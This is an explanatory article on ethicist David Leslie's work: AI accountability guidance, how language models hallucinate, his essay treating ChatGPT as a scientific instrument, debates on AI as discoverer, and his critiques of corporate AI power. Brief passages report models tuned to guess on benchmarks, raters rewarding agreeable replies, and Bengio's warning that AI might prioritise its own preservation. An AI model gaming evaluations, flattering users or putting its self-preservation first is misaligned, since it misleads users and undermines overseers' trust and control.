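# David Leslie on generative AI and scientific discovery

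## David Leslie and the arrival of ChatGPT in science, 2019–2023

David Leslie is an ethicist who studies the social effects of machine learning. He is Professor of Ethics, Technology and Society at Queen Mary University of London. At The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence, he wrote the British government's official guidance on AI ethics. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Leslie turned to generative AI, systems that produce new text, images, code or other content from patterns in their training data. He argues for using such systems as research instruments in his essay *Does the sun rise for ChatGPT?* (2025), and discusses corporate power and weak regulation in a group of writings on "future shock".

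By then he had spent some years asking who is accountable for a result that a machine produced, a question that runs through all of this work. He first encountered it in public administration, where the results were decisions about citizens.

### Posts

Leslie taught at Harvard, Yale and Princeton before he moved into British public policy. At Princeton he joined a 2017–2018 research collaboration on ethical dilemmas in AI governance, according to an older version of his Queen Mary University of London profile, *Professor David Leslie*. By June 2019 he was an Ethics Fellow in the Turing's public policy programme, and he later became the institute's Director of Ethics and Responsible Innovation Research. He took the Queen Mary chair alongside that directorship. His work for international bodies includes leading the writing of the impact assessment that accompanies the Council of Europe's AI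 convention, according to a biography in AIES's *Panels* (2025), a conference programme.

It is unclear whether he still holds the Turing post. His Queen Mary University of London profile listed the directorship in May 2026, but in November 2026 it listed only his chair. An undated Alan Turing Institute page, still online in August 2026, lists him as director. The omission is weak evidence that he has left, but only the chair can be stated with confidence as of December 2026.

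### The guidance of 2019 and 2020

Two UK government units reviewed the use of AI across the public sector between November 2018 and April 2019 and found that teams with AI projects needed more specific advice, according to the government's *A guide to using artificial intelligence in the public sector*. Leslie contributed the part on ethics and safety to the guidance that followed in 2019.

Leslie's argument in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) starts from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's definition of AI as the science of getting computers to do what takes intelligence when people do it. Leslie adds that when people do such work, others hold them responsible for the accuracy of their judgements and expect reasons. If an office hands the same work to a program, the public still wants reasons, but nobody can hold the program to account. Leslie calls this the accountability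 gap. The way organisations build AI makes the gap worse, because managers, data suppliers, engineers and front-line staff all contribute to the result and each can blame someone else.

He proposes to close the gap with two requirements, answerability and auditability. Answerability means an unbroken chain of people responsible for the system, from the first design decision to the final outcome, who can justify that outcome in plain language to someone without technical training. Auditability means that the builders keep records of where their data came from, how they processed it and how they trained and tested the model, so that outsiders can check the work. Leslie wants most of this done before a system goes into use. He ranks "anticipatory" accountability above the "remedial" kind, which comes after something has gone wrong.

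Leslie builds on this core with four values for deciding whether a project should go ahead at all (respect, connect, care and protect) and four principles for running it (fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency). He also sets out a governance process meant to apply both throughout the project. Fairness and sustainability are qualities that a system ought to have, while accountability and transparency let others hold its makers to them.

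Two passages on the people who use AI systems are more relevant to ChatGPT, which millions of people began using three years later. Leslie warns of automation bias, in which users trust a machine's supposed objectivity so much that they miss its faults or follow its output despite contrary evidence. Over time, they may lose the skill to do the task themselves. He warns equally of the reverse, in which users dismiss useful evidence because a machine produced it. His remedy includes training that avoids "anthropomorphic (or human-like) portrayals of AI systems" and presents them as aids to human judgement.

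The accountability argument does not depend on AI systems being unintelligent. Leslie calls them "inert and program-based machinery", a description readers may well dispute for later systems. But even if a program outperformed every expert in a field, there would be nobody to question, discipline or sue when it erred unless a person or organisation had agreed to answer for it. Evidence that a system is capable therefore does little to settle who is accountable for it.

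In May 2020, The Alan Turing Institute and the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published a companion work, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, with Leslie as a principal co-author. An independent review of the AI industry had called for such a framework in 2017, and the government commissioned it the following year. Its central rule is that there should be "no loss of accountability" when an AI system makes or helps make a decision. Anyone who would expect an explanation from a human decision-maker should get one from the people accountable for the system.

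The guidance also breaks "explanation" into parts that an organisation can actually deliver. In its summary, ICO's *Explaining decisions made with AI*, the regulator distinguishes six types:

- rationale: the reasons for the decision, in accessible terms
- responsibility: who developed and runs the system, and whom to ask for a human review
- data: what data went into the decision, and how
- fairness: the steps taken against bias
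- safety and performance: the steps taken to make the system accurate, reliable and secure
- impact: the effects on the individual and on society

It advises people to check whether a correlation makes sense in the case at hand before acting on it, because most of these systems find correlations and not causes. This advice would suit a laboratory as well as a benefits office.

The ICO describes this guidance as good practice, and it does not have the force of a statutory code. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute placed it under review after Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) recounts that the government's 2021 National AI Strategy called for an update to the 2019 guidance, and that the Turing team expanded it into eight workbooks between 2021 and 2023. ChatGPT appeared during that revision.

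### How a language model of 2023 produced text

ChatGPT ran on a large language model, a type of foundation model. Developers train foundation models on broad data and then adapt them to many tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two stages of training for GPT-4, which the company released in March 2023.

The first stage is prediction. The developer cuts an enormous body of text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given the opening of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares this forecast with the token that really follows and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the real one becomes a little more probable. It does this over and over, across the whole body of text. The result is a model that can put a probability on any passage by multiplying the steps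 together:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here each w is a token, and the bar means "given what came before". To write an answer, the software runs the model on the user's question, picks one of the likelier next tokens (usually with some randomness), adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. After "the capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris".

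In the second stage, OpenAI had trainers rank several replies to the same message, used the rankings to build a "reward model" that scores replies as a trainer would, and then tuned the chatbot to earn high scores. This turned a model that continued text into one that gives polite, orderly answers to questions, but it did not add a check on whether the answers are true. OpenAI acknowledged this in its list of the chatbot's limitations, which said that during this training "there's currently no source of truth".

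A model could therefore write fluently and still get facts wrong. Grammar, tone and the layout of a scientific abstract recur millions of times in the training text, so a model learns them very well. A particular melting point or the page numbers of a particular article may occur once or never, but the model still has to assign probabilities to the next token, and some number in the right format will rank highest. Scientific references are especially prone to this error because their form (surnames, year, title, journal, pages) is rigid but their contents are arbitrary. A chemist who asked the early ChatGPT for five papers on a catalyst could receive five well-formed references, some of them to papers that did not exist.

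Kalai, Nachum and colleagues later gave a more exact account of these errors, called hallucinations, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They relate the problem to the simpler one of sorting statements into true and false. When the training data give a model no way to tell a false statement from a fact, they argue, statistical pressure alone will lead it to produce some falsehoods. They also argue that tests can encourage guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth zero. Developers who tune their models for such tests therefore tune them to guess. If a wrong answer lost a point, a guess with probability p of being right would be worth 2p − 1, and guessing would score better than "I don't know" only when p was above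 one half. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the leading benchmarks.

Human feedback probably contributes as well, because raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) includes this finding and also cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. The proof doesn't establish how often errors occur on the questions a scientist would ask. Larger models, however, are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, meaning that their stated confidence roughly matches how often they are right. The models therefore have some usable signal of their own uncertainty, which the chatbots of 2023 used poorly.

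### Hopes and fears in 2023

More than a million people tried ChatGPT within days of its release. It appealed to scientists mostly for practical reasons. It could summarise an article, suggest where to start in an unfamiliar literature, draft a routine paragraph or improve the English of someone writing in a second language.

The worries followed from the way ChatGPT worked. In January 2023 Axios' *What ChatGPT can't do* made a common objection of the time, that the chatbot does not "know" anything and so has no standard for judging accuracy. Critics in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, thought its mistakes were inevitable given how OpenAI had trained it, and saw the same kinds of mistake as in earlier models. These judgements held up well for the first ChatGPT, the system they were about. Such mistakes are serious in science because readers use references to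 check claims. An invented reference wastes the reader's time if it is caught, and if it is published other authors may copy it.

Alongside these complaints, some people made the much larger claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was close. AGI is a hypothetical or disputed class of AI that can do most intellectual work at a human level. According to RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New* (2025), ChatGPT's release started a public quarrel over whether language models showed "sparks" of AGI. Talk of AGI had reached the technical literature by April 2023, when a survey of ChatGPT research was published as *One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI* (2023).

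The excitement had some basis. That survey reports that GPT-4 scored in the top tenth of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor had scored in the bottom tenth, and that people preferred its answers to the older model's on 70.2% of 5,214 prompts. The improvement took months. But a bar exam has known answers, and a preference score measures what human feedback trains a model to produce, so a physicist in 2023 could not judge from either figure whether such a system would ever find something new.

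Outsiders also had little to examine, because OpenAI, citing competition and safety, declined to disclose GPT-4's size, hardware or training compute, or how it had assembled the training data. A scientist therefore could not have obtained the equivalent of the 2020 guidance's "data explanation", an account of what went into an answer. The guidance itself did not apply to a chatbot helping with a literature review, because it covers decisions about individuals.

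In 2023 Leslie published a viewpoint, "Science in the age of large language models", with Abeba Birhane, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Sandra Wachter. The Mozilla Foundation's summary of it describes a scientific community both excited and concerned by the rapid spread of these models. It presents the four as experts in AI ethics and policy who point to the risks and call for responsible use, and it stresses good scientific practice and preserving trust in science. The summary also mentions newer models with "over 100 trillion parameters", but this figure is unreliable because OpenAI had not published a size for GPT-4. As a joint text, the viewpoint is evidence of a position that Leslie was willing to sign, and it places him in 2023 among those whose first concern was the conduct of scientists using the models.

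On 2 November 2023, during the British government's AI Safety Summit, Leslie led an event for a political audience at Queen Mary on the ethics of generative AI and the prospects for governing it equitably. The partners included the Turing and a parliamentary group on AI.

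## The argument of "Does the sun rise for ChatGPT?"

*AI and Ethics* published Leslie's essay online in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, and later placed it in its August 2025 issue (volume 5, issue 4, pages 3439–3444). Leslie therefore made the argument before the much stronger models of 2025 existed.

"Does the sun rise for ChatGPT?" responds to two developments that Leslie sees in the natural and applied sciences. Some scientists have fallen into "magical thinking" about the "take-off" of AGI, a rapid climb by AI systems to general intelligence. Researchers are also using generative AI more and more, which strains the norms, policies and standards of good research. Leslie answers both with a sober, deflationary view of these systems as "computational instruments embedded in warm-blooded research processes".

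Leslie presents the two developments as simultaneous. His argument needs a further link between them, since otherwise correcting the magical thinking would not help the norms. One plausible link is that people check colleagues and instruments differently. If a trusted colleague tells a chemist that a reaction works, the chemist will often use it without checking. The same chemist will first test a new spectrometer on samples of known composition to learn how far off its readings are. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a junior colleague may skip that test.

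The link is fairly loose, though. A doctoral student who pastes in an unchecked reference may have no opinion about AGI. And the automation bias that Leslie described in 2019 arises when people trust a machine because they think machines are objective. Telling such people that ChatGPT is a computational instrument could even increase that trust. Seeing ChatGPT as a tool helps only if people also treat it as good experimenters treat their tools, above all by finding out how often it is wrong.

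### What the tool view is meant to do

Leslie claims three benefits for the deflationary view. One, he argues, is that bursting the AGI bubble reduces some of the most serious threats to the ethos of science. This ethos consists of the shared norms, such as openness to criticism and answerability for claims, that make research trustworthy. The danger he names is "unreflective overreliance". An author who leaves out three data points owes a referee a reason that the referee can attack, and "the model suggested it" is not such a reason. Scientists can rely on tools without this harm. Biologists, for example, rely on DNA sequencers they could not build, but they can still report the error rate.

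He also expects the tool view to help researchers set limits on machine prediction in "communicative contexts of scientific discovery". These presumably include the lab meetings, seminars and referee reports where researchers work out what a result means. Leslie sees these settings as principal sites of "human empowerment, democratic agency, and creativity", and he argues that the tool view strengthens both the epistemic and the normative footing of science. The epistemic claim would be that science gets more things right when people debate results. The normative claim would be that people should help make the knowledge they live by, which could hold even if machines working alone got more things right.

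The remaining benefit Leslie describes is that researchers who treat generative AI as a tool can make more use of it. They can use it to explore search spaces with no practical limit, and biophysical data with too many dimensions for people to examine unaided. He wants them to use it "heuristically", as a source of suggestions about where to look, and then work together to design experiments and build theories from those suggestions.

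### An illustration: 10,000 compounds

The numbers in this example are invented. A laboratory has a library of 10,000 compounds, of which 100 are active against a disease target. Testing is slow, so the researchers rank the library with a model and test only the top 200. Sixty of those are active.

| | Active | Inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked by the model | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not picked | 40 | 9,760 | 9,800 |
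| Whole library | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The hit rate rises from 1% (100 in 10,000) to 30% (60 in 200). Finding 60 active compounds by random testing would have taken roughly 6,000 tests instead of 200. The model can produce this large gain without understanding any chemistry.

The hit rate does not explain why the 60 compounds work. They may all be variants of one molecule, in which case the laboratory has made one discovery rather than 60. Some may interfere with the test, for instance by glowing at the wavelength the detector reads, without acting on the disease target. To find out why the compounds work, somebody has to propose a mechanism and think of an experiment that could refute it.

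Test design is hard because a real laboratory that tested 200 compounds would not know about the 40 active ones the model missed. The table includes them only because the example is invented. The laboratory could test a random sample of the 9,800 rejected compounds, but if 40 of those are active, a sample of 200 would contain none of them about 44% of the time, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that the model had missed nothing.

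The comparison with random picking also overstates the model's benefit. If an experienced chemist choosing 200 compounds by hand would have found 20 active ones, the improvement is threefold, not thirtyfold. The 30% hit rate also doesn't carry over to libraries with a different share of active compounds. The model picks 60% of the active compounds and about 1.4% of the inactive ones (140 of 9,900). At those rates, it would pick about 147 compounds from a library with only 10 active ones in 10,000, and 6 of those picks, or 4%, would be active.

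Somebody then has to decide whether it is acceptable to drop the 9,800, when the safest drug may be among the 40, and which of the 60 should be tested in animals and later in people. Whoever decides must also answer for those choices. If a patient comes to harm, investigators will ask who made them and on what grounds. In his 2019 guidance, Leslie asked for the same accountability from public offices.

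Machines can do much of this work. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes AI systems that contribute at every step between observation and theory, and "self-driving" laboratories where robots carry out experiments designed by AI. *Automating Pursuitworthiness* (2026) examines whether machine-learning systems already fill part of the role of "researcher". People may therefore keep explanation and test design only as long as they do them better than machines or choose to keep them. Responsibility is harder to hand over because it depends on whom others can hold accountable.

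### Does the rule need the theory?

Leslie holds that the models are computational instruments and that scientists should use them inside a research process that people run. If the first claim turned out to be false, would his advice to scientists still hold?

Greater capability would mostly not weaken the case against AI authorship. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, rules out AI authorship because AI systems cannot assume responsibility or legal liability. That reason, like Leslie's accountability argument of 2019, does not depend on how capable the systems are. A legislature could make AI systems liable, but no test of their abilities would settle whether it should.

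*How should the advent of large language models affect the practice* (2023) brings together four positions. Schulz and colleagues expect working with a language model to be much like working with a research assistant or doctoral student. Bender and colleagues consider many uses "contrary to the norms of science". Marelli and colleagues want clear principles, including transparency and accountability. Botvinick and Gershman want people to keep choosing the problems and human understanding to remain the goal of science. Despite their differences, all of them stress that science is social and that scientists must protect its integrity.

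One can keep Leslie's rule even without calling AI "just a tool." *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) grants that the boundary between tools and contributors is blurring, and proposes a scheme called CRediT-AIR for recording how much AI did at each stage of a project and how autonomously. The scheme formally recognizes AI systems without making them authors, and human researchers keep full responsibility for the results.

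Philosophers have long distinguished the context of discovery (how someone came by an idea) from the context of justification (the grounds for accepting it). August Kekulé supposedly got the structure of benzene from a dream, but nobody counts the dream as evidence. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, uses the distinction to argue that scientists may still reach justified breakthroughs using a neural network whose workings nobody can follow, because the justification comes from the wider process around it. On this view, the laboratory's tests justify accepting the 60 hits, regardless of what picked them.

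*From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) objects that discovery and justification are often intertwined, since judgements about a model's reliability already guide what researchers investigate next. The screening example supports this objection, because nobody tested the 9,800 rejected compounds and the laboratory's only justification for rejecting them was the model's ranking.

*The Socratic PAUSE* also rejects the idea that AI should make discoveries and people should justify them afterwards, because AI may produce claims faster than scientific communities can understand them, audit them or decide who is responsible for them. Mathematicians were still examining a 166-page result on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, when hundreds more AI-generated manuscripts arrived.

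The rules for using the models depend on facts about them such as their error rates and the volume of their output. Leslie's rule does not require settling whether a model has a mind.

His epistemic claim about communication is more open to challenge. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) holds that the person, AI system or combination of the two that is demonstrably most reliable at a task should get the greatest epistemic weight. If models became better than people at judging evidence, that principle would shift some of the judging from people to models. Legal responsibility could stay where it was, since the same work treats it as a separate matter. But Leslie would then have to defend human participation on democratic grounds alone.

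### Can an AI system be a discoverer?

*The Change-Driver Account of Scientific Discovery* (2023) raised the questions of who the user is if AI is only a tool in a discovery, and whether AI might be a discoverer in its own right. It left both open. Leslie writes about AI in the language of instruments, which suggests that people make the discoveries. In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery* (2025), Duede and Friedman argue that AI systems can make them too.

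"Does the sun rise for ChatGPT?" argues mainly against Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini (2025), who holds in *Can AI Make Scientific Discoveries?* that discovery is an achievement requiring a level of competence and self-reflection that AI does not yet have. Two cases make this view attractive. In 1974, farmers digging a well near Xi'an found fragments of the Terracotta Army. In 2004, palaeontologists who had searched Arctic rocks for years found *Tiktaalik*, a long-sought intermediate between fish and four-legged animals. Most people would call the palaeontologists discoverers but say that the farmers stumbled on something, and the difference seems to be competence.

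Duede and Friedman answer with the example of Jocelyn Bell Burnell. As a second-year doctoral student in 1967, she noticed a regularly repeating "scruff" on the chart recorder of a new radio telescope. She could not explain it or tell whether it conflicted with any astrophysical model. Antony Hewish and others worked out that it came from a new kind of object, a pulsar. Duede and Friedman argue that it would be absurd to deny that Bell Burnell discovered it, so deep competence cannot be a requirement for discovery.

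They propose instead that discovering means spanning an "epistemic gap". Bell Burnell revealed a gap between what astronomers could account for and what the telescope recorded. The *Tiktaalik* team bridged a gap that biologists already knew about. On this account, the farmers did neither, because they hit the pottery by accident.

A machine could meet this standard. Duede and Friedman's real example is online bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and a packer must place each without knowing what comes next, using as few bins as possible. A common rule, best-fit, puts each item where it leaves the least room. Researchers had a language model write short programs for scoring the open bins. They ran each program on test sequences, kept those that used the fewest bins, and gave good ones back to the model to improve. After about a million rounds they had a rule nobody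 had considered before, which packs tightly but tends to avoid leaving small, useless gaps. Given an item of size 35 and two bins with room for 45 and 70, best-fit always takes the first and leaves a space of 10, while a rule of the new kind can take the second and leave a space of 35.

The model had no special training in mathematics, and the set-up included nothing like reflection by the model on its own competence. Duede and Friedman still credit the AI system with the discovery, arguing that the human researchers could not have made it alone.

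If AI systems deserve credit because scientists could not have made the discovery without them, then so does Bell Burnell's radio telescope, which nobody credits. Duede and Friedman exclude calculators and PCR, the standard method of copying DNA, because these only speed up work that people could in principle do anyway, but a radio telescope does far more than speed up looking. They could answer that a telescope only delivers data, whereas the AI systems, in their words, "figured out" a solution. But figuring something out is a cognitive achievement, and their theory was supposed not to require one. Bell Burnell's case also supports their argument less than they need it to. She lacked the theory, but she knew what the rest of the sky looked like on her charts and kept gathering data on the odd patch, which is a modest kind of competence.

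None of this proves that machines cannot discover. That conclusion can always be made true by definition. *Defining and Exploring the Intelligence Space* (2023), for example, defines a discoverer as a finder with intentions, and on its account AI systems currently have no purposes, so they are at best finders. Such a definition would add little to Leslie's argument, because a laboratory would face the same decisions about checking and responsibility whatever it called the system.

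Leslie would do better to let Duede and Friedman call an AI system a discoverer. He would concede little, because they do not think that this makes the system a scientist or a candidate for prizes. They suggest that in some cases the discoverer may be a collective that includes AI systems. They also grant that existing systems typically lack "standing", the social position from which a person can put a finding to a scientific community, although they see this as a historical accident that institutions will soon have little reason to preserve.

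More usefully for Leslie, Duede and Friedman describe what the human capacities still do. A scientist who has to explain why a finding matters filters out weak claims before colleagues spend time and money on them. A scientist who knows the limits of her methods helps others see which methods deserve further investment. Duede and Friedman conclude that if AI systems discover things without these abilities, scientific institutions must find other ways to do the same work. This is close to Leslie's concern for the human side of discovery. If he accepted their argument, though, he could no longer simply infer that people make the discoveries because AI is a tool, and would have to argue for the human role directly.

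### Knowledge made in conversation

Leslie treats communication among researchers as central to discovery. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe it in much more detail. Individuals introduce new ideas to a field, and small groups of experts then argue over them, mostly in speech. Papers record some of this later, and by the time a result is ready for routine use, the dispute is largely over. Language models learn from the written record, so they are weakest on the newest knowledge.

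Collins and Thorne's main case is a paper by a university physicist who attacked the standard design of gravitational-wave detectors. Collins sent it to a small group of specialists and asked whether they would follow it up. One remarked that its author clearly knew how to write a scientific paper, but the group chose not to study it further. They had never heard of the journal or the author, the citations stayed within a closed circle, and the style resembled that of "cranky" attacks on relativity. Physicists learn to make such judgements during their apprenticeship and could not easily turn them into rules. Collins and Thorne admit that a model might happen to derive similar criteria from patterns in the literature. But they think physicists would not accept this as a substitute, because a filter based on what people already write about would reject every radical idea from the outset.

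In an older case that involves no judgement of quality, scientists who tried to build an early type of carbon dioxide laser from circuit diagrams naturally set its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser failed. Those in touch with a group that had a working laser mounted the capacitor upside down above the electrode, as that group did. This kept one wire short and its inductance low, though a builder could succeed without knowing that inductance mattered. The explanation appeared in the literature only later, so a model trained on the early papers would have lacked the detail needed to make the laser work.

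*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) sets Collins and Thorne against Budding on whether a language model can have tacit knowledge of this sort. Budding argues that models can acquire it in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense, which is roughly an internal structure that systematically causes the right behaviour. The two sides may be talking past each other, because Budding means something inside one system, while Collins and Thorne mean something that a group of experts holds collectively and passes on by talking.

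Collins and Thorne are less convincing about originality. They rate language models at PhD level for searching the literature but not for original thought, and they attribute sudden improvements largely to people having written more down or adjusted the models. That doesn't explain the AI-generated mathematics of autumn 2026 well, because nobody had written the answers down. They allow a role for machines in "hypernormal" science, such as molecular biology, where experts agree so fully on methods that progress means solving set puzzles. Compound screening fits that description well. Mathematics might fit it too, given its agreed rules of proof, but Collins and Thorne would then have to accept that solving a famous open problem takes no creativity.

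Their point about speech could also become outdated. They think models may soon learn from spoken conversation, if they cannot already, and they call this a dangerous development. Scientists control who takes part in their expert conversations, but there is no comparable limit on the data that go into a model. This worry supports Leslie's case better than their doubts about machine intelligence do, because it would remain even if the models were brilliant. A research group that let a model learn from its meetings would still have to decide whose talk to include and which of the model's suggestions to consider.

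## Corporate power and weak regulation in the "future shock" essays, 2023–2026

Leslie advises laboratories to treat language models as instruments, but they still get those models from companies. A company chooses the training data, decides when to release the model and can change it after a laboratory has tested it. Careful laboratory practice gives scientists little control over these decisions. Leslie writes about the companies in a separate group of works, mostly in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, for which he edited a special issue on generative AI with Francine Berman and Ralf Herbrich.

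The issue borrows its title from Alvin Toffler's 1970 book *Future Shock*, about societies that fail to adapt to rapid change. Leslie wrote an article for the issue, also called *Future Shock*, with Antonella Maia Perini, then a research associate at the Turing. They ask why governments failed to adapt to generative AI. When ChatGPT appeared, people in industry, universities, government and civil society had already done much work on standards and policies for responsible AI, including Leslie's own 2019 guidance. Yet as companies rushed their products onto the market, public worry grew and effective rules did not follow. Leslie and Perini (2024) call this mismatch an international policy and governance crisis. They attribute it to a lack of the means to govern AI as the risks were growing.

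### Laws without enforcement

Copyright and data-protection law already covered much of what the companies were doing, but Leslie and Perini find wide gaps in enforcement. A novelist, for example, may have a right to stop a company from copying her book, or to charge for it, but she can't use that right until she knows the book was in the training data, and the company may never tell her. Queen Mary University of London's *Future Shock* describes a June 2024 event at which Nicola Solomon of the Creators' Rights Alliance asked for licences, payment and openness about the use of creative work.

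Regulators also lacked people who understood AI. The Alan Turing Institute had described this problem in more detail in 2023, in written evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models. The evidence pools the views of many Turing researchers. Its use of Leslie's 2019 guidance and a 2022 report on regulators that he co-wrote does not make him its author. British ministers wanted existing regulators to police AI in their own sectors but had allocated no new money for it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, was building expertise, while smaller regulators might have very little. A model used in hospitals, banks and schools could also fall outside every regulator's remit, or under several that interpret the same principles differently, and companies could then seek the least demanding oversight.

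Leslie and Perini object that the public has too little say in technical standards. Regulators often let companies show compliance by following a standard, so the people who write standards help determine what the law requires in practice. The Turing researchers found 345 standards relevant to trustworthy AI in an online observatory, and none specifically addressed language models. Roundtable participants said that small firms and civil society groups had trouble finding the money and time to take part in setting standards, or even learning which ones were being prepared.

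Leslie and Perini also blame evasion through "ethics washing", in which a company advertises its principles instead of changing its conduct, and through state-supported deregulation. Ethics washing is harder to prove than a missing budget because an outsider usually can't tell whether a company is sincere about a principle until keeping it costs the company money.

### Larger models and a few large companies

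In discussing risk, Leslie and Perini separate the growth of the models from the growth of the industry. As developers used more data, parameters and computing power, the training data became too large for anyone to know properly, and the models became harder to explain and gained abilities nobody had predicted. Leslie and Perini give the example of poetry, which a large model writes convincingly and a smaller one does not, for reasons they could not explain.

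Rapid commercial release then exposed far more people to these faults. A flaw in one council's program affects that council's residents, but if thousands of companies build the same model into their products, its flaws and any trick for misusing it affect all their customers at once.

A few large technology companies controlled the data, computing power and skilled staff that the technology required, and so largely decided its direction and pace. Myers West makes the same claim in *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI*, written for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry. Rahman (2025), in *Is Another AI Possible?*, reports that industry accounts for 90.2% of notable AI models, and that private companies invested $109.1 billion in AI in 2024, about twenty times the $5.3 billion of public spending.

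These figures show how far universities and governments have fallen behind, but not how concentrated the industry is, since five companies or fifty could produce the same 90.2%. Rahman's supply-chain argument makes a better case for concentration: companies such as Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control most of the chips and cloud computing that everyone else depends on. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on Rahman's list but make some of the strongest models, so concentration is probably more severe in computing than in model development.

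### Who should answer for the effects

Leslie and Perini hold these companies chiefly responsible because they let market values guide the technology and moved too fast. The two also blame governments for failing to enforce laws and for relaxing rules.

The argument about speed has a weakness, because a company without rivals has little reason to hurry. If the leading companies rushed out their products, competition among them seems a likelier cause than the power each of them held. The Turing researchers list a "race to the bottom" between companies among the obstacles to regulation. Breaking up a concentrated industry could add companies to the race, whereas slowing the race may require companies to cooperate. The Turing researchers suggested legal exemptions so that competition law would not stop companies from working together on safety.

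Foundation models also make Leslie's older idea of accountability harder to apply. In 2019 he wanted an unbroken chain of responsible people from design to outcome. Now one company trains the model, another adapts it and a hospital buys the result, so the chain crosses several organisations and each can blame the others. The Turing researchers wanted stricter legal control of the largest companies, including legal responsibility for what their base models produce. They also raised the option of making developers prove that a system has the required properties and having a competent outside body check the proof. Blame would still need to be divided, because it would be odd to hold only the first company liable if the second had removed a safeguard.

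Leslie's most radical remedy is to treat AI as a global public utility under democratic control, with communities helping to set its agenda. He and sixteen co-authors, including Ashurst, propose this in a companion article, *Frontier AI, Power, and the Public Interest*, which discusses the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and the G7's Hiroshima Process. Officials spoke of a turning point in history but settled for voluntary commitments, non-binding codes and light-touch safety institutes. Leslie and colleagues think the officials neglected the main question of who decides what gets built and who benefits.

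This could resemble water supply, where a regulator limits the price, inspects the water and makes the company serve everyone in its area. But water, unlike AI, changes little from year to year, and its regulator is backed by a state. A global AI utility would need an international body with authority over American and Chinese companies. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) describes international AI governance as at risk of failure, and Chatham House also finds that no international institution has made substantial progress on it. The proposal is useful as a statement of who ought to be in charge, but there is no institution to carry it out.

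### Disagreements about the danger

The special issue appeared in May 2024. When the editors discussed it at an online panel in December 2023, they still expected to publish it in January, according to Meng and Berman (2024), in *Future Shock*. The issue included a policy forum of short opinion pieces, which Leslie co-edited and launched at Queen Mary on 20 June 2024.

The speakers that day had different worries, according to Queen Mary University of London's summary. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned that AI systems might become smarter than people and put their own preservation first. Rachel Coldicutt, who runs the consultancy Careful Industries, questioned the media's focus on such "existential risks" and the power relations behind it. Shmyla Khan of the Digital Rights Foundation argued against "policy panics" and for more attention to the Global South. Leslie singled out "dual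 use", the possibility that people could turn generative AI into a weapon. At the November 2023 event held alongside the safety summit, he had focused on children and called the neglect of AI's effects on them a "ticking timebomb", according to Queen Mary University of London's *Professor David Leslie Leads AI Fringe Event* (2023). At the same event, Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO had argued that computing capacity, skills and energy are concentrated in a few places.

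Khan's objection applies to Leslie too, since "shock" and "crisis" are alarming words. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, finds that the British government changed its approach to AI in response to a perceived crisis, which it saw as a threat to humanity. Alarm can lead governments to act without addressing the harms that Leslie's group cares about most.

In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024), Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues, with Leslie as last author, argue that attention to speculative dangers has hidden pressing social and ethical problems. They sort the models' risks and harms into 14 categories and map them by their effects on individuals, society and the living environment.

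Much the same group put less weight on novelty in *Towards a sociotechnical ecology of artificial intelligence* (Domínguez Hernández, Perini and colleagues, 2025), again with Leslie as last author. The paper describes large-scale AI as a web of people, practices and unequal flows of resources. "Sociotechnical" here means that a system's safety and performance depend on institutions, labour and power as well as on design, as Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026) explains. The 2025 paper's method, "infrastructural inversion", brings into view what users normally overlook. For a chatbot, this would include the data centre, its electricity supply and the workers who label data.

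Domínguez Hernández and colleagues conclude that new AI systems "are not unprecedented", because they rest on older infrastructure and market relations. A year earlier, Leslie and Perini had written of "unprecedented scaling and centralization". Both claims can be true if the size is new but the owners are not. The later account suggests that a remedy will take longer, because a shock passes once society adapts, but old market relations can't be expected to change by themselves.

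The 2025 paper has four recommendations:

- decentralise AI infrastructure
- pursue environmental justice and respect for different kinds of knowledge, through governance that makes room for many worldviews
- govern data, and the work of preparing it, across borders
- strengthen international coordination, participation and solidarity

Decentralisation would be the most useful of these to scientists, for instance if it gave universities enough public computing power to train and inspect their own models. It does not fit easily with the idea of a single global utility, though a federation of local utilities might satisfy both.

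### The diagnosis and the laws of 2025–2026

Leslie and Perini's criticism that there was no effective regulation has become less accurate since 2024. The European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web (August 2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

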